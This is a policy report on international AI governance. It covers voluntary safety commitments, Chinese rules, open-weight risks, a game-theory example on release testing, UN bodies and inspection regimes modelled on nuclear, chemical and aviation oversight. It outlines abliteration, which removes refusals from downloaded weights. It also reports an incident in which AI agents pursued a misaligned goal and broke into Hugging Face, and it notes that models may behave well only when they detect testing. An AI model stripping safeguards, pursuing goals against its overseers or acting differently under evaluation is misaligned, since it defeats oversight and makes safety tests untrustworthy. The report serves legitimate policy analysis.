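Google and Meta have accepted some commitments. Both joined the White House accord, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*, and Google signed the whole EU Code. Pressure from Washington does not fully explain their choices, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government stayed out. Meta has at least been consistent in Europe. When it refused the EU Code, it also argued that the Code would slow frontier model development there and hurt European companies that build on those models.

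### China's rules and the promises of Chinese companies

Chinese developers are absent from most of these agreements, but they are regulated at home. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the regulator can block a chatbot's launch, a power the EU's AI Office has only in urgent cases.

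For example, under a technical standard from 2024, a company should keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers. A separate set has at least 500 questions the model ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. At least 500 more questions are legitimate, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

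These rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, including about politics. They don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to people in mainland China. A high refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a model could break into a computer network. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance.

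In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to test models by attacking them, keep data and infrastructure secure, and be more transparent. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these do not include a promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made that promise in Seoul, but none of them published a safety framework on time.

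A missing Chinese signature does not mean that a company does no testing, but other governments rarely see the results. The agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers may eventually do more to change this than inviting Chinese companies to sign European texts.

### Models that anyone can copy

Most controls on a frontier model, such as checking who the customers are and switching the model off, depend on a single provider running it. These controls stop working once people download the weights, because each user then runs a separate copy.

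The user can leave out any separate software that blocks dangerous requests. Removing the refusals trained into the model takes only a little more work. In a method called abliteration, someone gives the model harmful and harmless requests, records its internal activity, and calculates the average difference between the two kinds of request. That difference often captures much of what makes the model refuse. They then alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern, which usually leaves most of its other abilities intact. This takes far less computing than training the model did.

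The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge this danger, but the text published by the Government of the Netherlands also stresses the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety. The American institute's tests of DeepSeek's models showed that these benefits are real.

After a developer releases a model's weights, governments still have some options, but they can no longer rely on one company to control the model. A model with 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each needs 400 gigabytes of memory, and therefore several data-centre chips, which most people would rent. Governments could regulate the cloud companies that rent out these chips and the websites that host altered copies of the model. These controls would miss smaller models, which can run on a laptop.

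### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to finish similar models. Each can test fully or release early. If both test fully, they share the market with safe products and get 3 each. If only one releases early, it takes the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both release early, they split the market with less reliable products and get 1 each.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
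|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A releases early** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A does better by releasing early whether it expects B to test (4 against 3) or to release early (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both release early and get 1, although each would get 3 if both tested. This is the worry behind the clauses in company safety frameworks that let a developer do less when its rivals are less careful.

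Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for releasing early.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A releases early** | A 2, B 0 | A −1, B −1 |

Testing is now better for A whether B tests (3 against 2) or releases early (0 against −1), and the same is true for B. Both test and get 3, so both gain from a rule that would punish them for releasing early. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if companies that released early were certain to pay it. If the regulator catches only half of all early releases, a penalty of 2 costs a company an average of 1 per early release, which is just too little.

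The result changes if B is outside the regulator's reach. A still tests, because it would be penalized otherwise. B faces no penalty, so it releases early and gets 4 instead of 3. A gets 0, less than the 1 it would get with no rule, so it has good reason to lobby against the rule or move abroad.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs for real developers. They leave out harm to the public, which is the main reason for having a rule. They also leave out the damage a disastrous release would do to the company itself and each company's uncertainty about what its rival is doing. Companies also compete again with every new model, so they can reward or punish each other's earlier behaviour, which the table ignores. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra without the threat of a legal penalty, so for some companies the gain from releasing early may be smaller than the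 table assumes.

### Three ways to reach outsiders

**Access to a large market** is the most direct response to outsiders, because the EU's AI Act binds foreign developers that sell in the EU whether or not they have signed an agreement. In the example, suppose a quarter of the 4 that B gains from an early release comes from a market that would shut it out. B would be left with 3, the same as it gets from testing. B does better by testing if the market provides more than a quarter of the gain, but if it provides only a tenth, B keeps 3.6 and releases early anyway.

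A company can also treat markets separately, testing a model fully before releasing it in Europe but releasing it earlier everywhere else. Meta went further in 2024, when it released its Llama 3.2 models that process images under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

Italy's experience with DeepSeek in January 2025 shows another limit. The company told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download its model weights.

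Home governments may also retaliate. At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening screws on US tech companies" and said America would not accept it. Even so, making market access conditional on compliance has achieved more than any declaration. OpenAI put an Irish subsidiary in charge of EU compliance, and Meta has to justify its own safety measures to the EU's AI Office despite refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

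Buyers and insurers could put pressure on developers without a treaty. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator had examined, and an insurer could charge the model's developer more. This pressure works best against ordinary failures that hurt the customer. A bank has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which barely exist for frontier AI, so they may decline the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. This pressure would also not reach someone who downloads free weights to use at home, because they need no contract or insurance.

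Partial agreements can grow. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on 9 November and said the text was open to new endorsements. By the next morning the Dutch list had nine, including Britain, which had refused the previous Paris text. The new version also added verification to the areas that need immediate results, so in this case the text did not weaken as the group grew. But growth is not guaranteed, since Sakana AI was missing from the later list.

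The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. It began with 24 countries and the European Community, and every UN member eventually joined. But it restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so those countries lost more trade as membership grew. The Paris Call has no such provision. In the two-company example, B gains most from releasing early when A is testing. A voluntary agreement that persuades more companies to test can therefore make skipping the tests more profitable for a company that holds out.

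## Proposals for an international inspection body

A government needs to know which developers are careless before it can shut them out of its market. In September 2026, the leaders behind the Call for Control asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when a model crosses a capability threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text.

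Developers currently decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra its highest cyber rating. An institution that convened states when a model crossed a threshold would have to rely on the company to report it, or send its own inspectors.

### What the UN can do now

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither can require a company to disclose anything. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research and publish one "non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs. They may not cover military AI, and their secretariat must work within existing UN resources.

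The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can still work quickly. It published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Panel found that an agent in a real system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It concluded that stopping the agents this time does not ensure that people could stop more capable ones.

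Outsiders could study this incident because the companies had investigated it. Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 steps that the agents took over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). If both companies had kept quiet, the Panel could not have ordered either one to hand over any logs.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and others for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The resolution encourages companies to support the Panel and the Dialogue with voluntary contributions, for example towards travel for people from developing countries, but does not ask them for information about their models. After the 2027 Dialogue in New York, governments will review the UN's wider agreement on digital technology and may change both bodies' terms. That review would be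 a natural occasion to propose something stronger.

The UN Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle order them to make AI developers report dangerous models, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke as invited guests at the 2026 meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot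 be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). China called for shared global governance, while the United States rejected international controls (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). The Council's record on AI so far consists of debates, statements and warnings, which fits the title of NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

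### Three systems that already reach private firms

Governments have put private industries under international checks before. In each system, the international organisation deals with states, which deal with the firms.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Their aviation laws and how they license and supervise airlines |
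| Who inspects | The convention's own inspectorate in The Hague | The agency's inspectors | ICAO audits the state; the state inspects the airlines |
| How firms keep secrets | Negotiated access to sensitive areas | Limited access to sensitive equipment; confidentiality rules for staff | Auditors mainly examine the regulator's work |
| What follows a breach | National penalties for the firm; loss of rights for the state; referral to the UN | Referral to the Security Council | Published findings; other states can ban the country's airlines |

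Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory that uses more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, must tell its national authority, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. If the factory uses more than ten tonnes, inspectors can visit with 48 hours' notice. They compare the records with the equipment and may take samples. To protect the factory's recipes, they can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the convention. An AI inspector could similarly run a fixed set of tests and learn only whether the model had passed.

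The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepts its inspections at private plants, although US law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The convention also restricts trade in the more dangerous chemicals with countries outside it. Its penalties for states are weaker. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after Syrian forces had used chemical weapons against civilians.

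The IAEA audits stocks of nuclear material. Plant operators record how much uranium and plutonium they hold, their governments report the totals, and inspectors weigh, sample and seal the material. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it tries to detect the loss of that much. Operators of enrichment plants can keep the details of their centrifuges hidden from inspectors.

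After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA then sought wider rights of access and began to consider intelligence from national services. To reassure those services, it limited the number of staff who saw the material and had them sign nondisclosure agreements (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would not cover most frontier models.

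The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of airlines rather than inspecting the airlines themselves, and publishes the results. Other countries impose the consequences. If the American regulator finds that a state's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that state's airlines from the United States, and China and the EU have related policies. ICAO also helps countries improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

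Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the fall. An audit of a regulator can also miss a failure in one product, and the 737 MAX came from a country with one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators.

### The designs of 2023 and the appeals of 2026

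*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. A commission of experts would build agreement on the facts, which the UN Panel now partly does. A joint project would carry out safety research, and a public-private partnership would give more countries access to powerful models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN Panel.

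Monitoring could rely on countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or on an organisation auditing their regulators. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and go inside them. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. Negotiators struggled over inspections for the chemical weapons treaty and never agreed on any for the biological weapons treaty.

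Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that follows the ICAO approach. It would certify countries whose laws met minimum standards and whose regulators could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The design includes an optional rule that countries must write these trade bans into their own laws to be certified. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. The rule's advantage is that the punishment follows automatically unless governments act to stop it. However, the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to drop the bans as well.

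Two of the co-authors worked at Microsoft, and the plan suits large developers in one respect, since international officials would inspect them only if their own government asked. The researchers had a better reason for this choice, which was that close inspection of the most advanced companies would probably spread their technical secrets. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Small countries without the staff to supervise a developer could ask the organisation to do it.

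The 2026 proposals have more political weight but much less detail. The Call for Control does not specify whether its institution would inspect companies or audit governments. At the Security Council, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Bengio asked for a shared incident reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI.

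Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons. He also wanted states to work out how to verify what models can do (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). The ban would be easy to sign, because a 1972 treaty already prohibits the weapons themselves. Without verification, it would share that treaty's main weakness, the lack of inspections.

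### One model's route to market

Suppose a developer in a certified country plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example of the EU's compute threshold. Training it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models above roughly 10²⁴ operations. This model is well above that threshold, so the developer would need a licence under their proposal.

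1. **Declaration.** The developer already holds a company licence, for which it had to show good security and a record of compliance. Before training, it tells its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use.
2. **Training.** It rents 10,000 chips from a licensed data centre, which may not serve unlicensed developers and must report large training runs. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes about 104 days. If the data centre's records show that the chips were busy for 200 days, the regulator should ask what else the developer trained.
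3. **Evaluation.** The developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator sets conditions for release, including protection against copying and harmful retraining.
4. **Certification.** The international organisation never sees the model. It examines whether the regulator has adequate laws, competent staff and a record of enforcing the rules.
5. **Market access.** Other members admit the model because it comes from a certified country.

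If a national regulator approved dangerous models without checking them properly, the country could lose its certificate, and all its developers, including the careful ones, would lose their foreign markets. Developers would therefore have a reason to want a strict regulator. But the penalty is so drastic that members might hesitate to use it, especially against a country whose models their own businesses depend on.

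The organisation would also have to decide which national laws were good enough. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions' laws cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen do so by describing the model or the content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A model could therefore need a licence in one certified country and fall outside the law in another.

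Import bans would be harder to enforce than in aviation because aircraft landings are easy to observe, while a finished car does not show which AI model helped design it. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, since providers need customers, contracts and payments.

### What inspectors could check

Computing is the most promising thing to inspect, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in one place or a few connected places. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and Trager and colleagues suggested a registry that gives each one a unique number. They also expected that regulators could confirm that a developer ran the declared project on the declared hardware, but in 2023 the method for doing so was only a research proposal.

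Their thresholds would also leave a gap, because they suggest licensing only data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. At the speed in the example, 900 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 32 days, so a developer could train a model that needed a licence in a data centre too small to need one. Faster chips would widen the gap. The researchers acknowledge that it might be better to define data centres by total computing power, and that developers might split a job between several sites.

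Inspectors could check **test results** by repeating the tests. This can take few resources once the tests exist, as the British institute's cyber exercise showed. However, it requires access to the right version of the model, and it works poorly when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Inspectors could check **release** most easily, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret.

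Improvements in algorithms are much harder to monitor. If a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10²⁴ operations should fall to 10²³. But the developer and its government will want to keep the discovery secret from rivals, who may have nationals on the organisation's staff. Regulators could partly address this by comparing the computation used to train a model with its test scores, which would show that training had become more efficient without revealing how.

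Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Within a few years, an inspectorate that watched only the largest data centres would therefore miss new systems as capable as those it once covered.

A company's internal use of its models may be the hardest thing to verify. Data centre records can show the chips were busy, but a model serving customers can use them in much the same way as one helping to design its successor. Inspectors would need to see what the model was doing, which would mean reading the company's most valuable research. Ho and colleagues hoped automated monitoring might allow closer inspection without exposing secrets.

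Counting AI models the way inspectors account for nuclear material would not reveal that someone had copied one. A plant's total falls when plutonium goes missing, but copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place.

### National rules, industry standards or a moratorium

Supporters of national rules can point out that governments already have courts, police and the power to fine companies, while a new organisation would take years to build. Agreeing on international standards is slow, as Ho and colleagues concede, and AI is changing quickly. National rules can also be strict. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, demanded that every country license AI before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country could adopt all of these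 measures without waiting for a treaty.

A country's rules do not protect it from models developed elsewhere. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* argues that purely national and regional approaches will not be enough, because harm from AI can spread across borders. A large market such as the EU can influence foreign developers by itself, but most countries would have to act together to do so.

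Industry standards are another option, and private bodies can often move faster than diplomats. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names, works well, although some governments complain that they have too little say. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns that a certificate can become a symbol with little real practice behind it, and that a certification programme can fail to achieve its goals. It recommends basing certificates mainly on lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. For frontier models, though, the technical criteria matter most, because well-trained staff can still build a model that breaks into a company network.

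More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Developers often reply that they cannot stop while their rivals continue. Bengio rejected this argument at the Security Council, calling the race "the product of choices" that the companies themselves had made. Companies do have choices, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026. But those delays lasted weeks, and a long pause by a few companies would leave frontier development to the others.

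A moratorium on very large training runs would have to include at least the United States and China, and would probably need inspectors, since each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It would be easier to verify than a licensing system in one respect, because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was running such a job, not judge whether the resulting model was safe. The limit on computing power would have to fall as algorithms improved, and would eventually cover computers that universities and ordinary businesses use.

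The details of a ban greatly affect how easy it is to check. Aguirre's demands include a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The halt targets one of the most serious dangers, but it would be hard to check because the work takes place inside companies, on the same chips they use for everything else. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would stop many harmless models too, but inspectors could start enforcing it with a list of data centres and their electricity bills.
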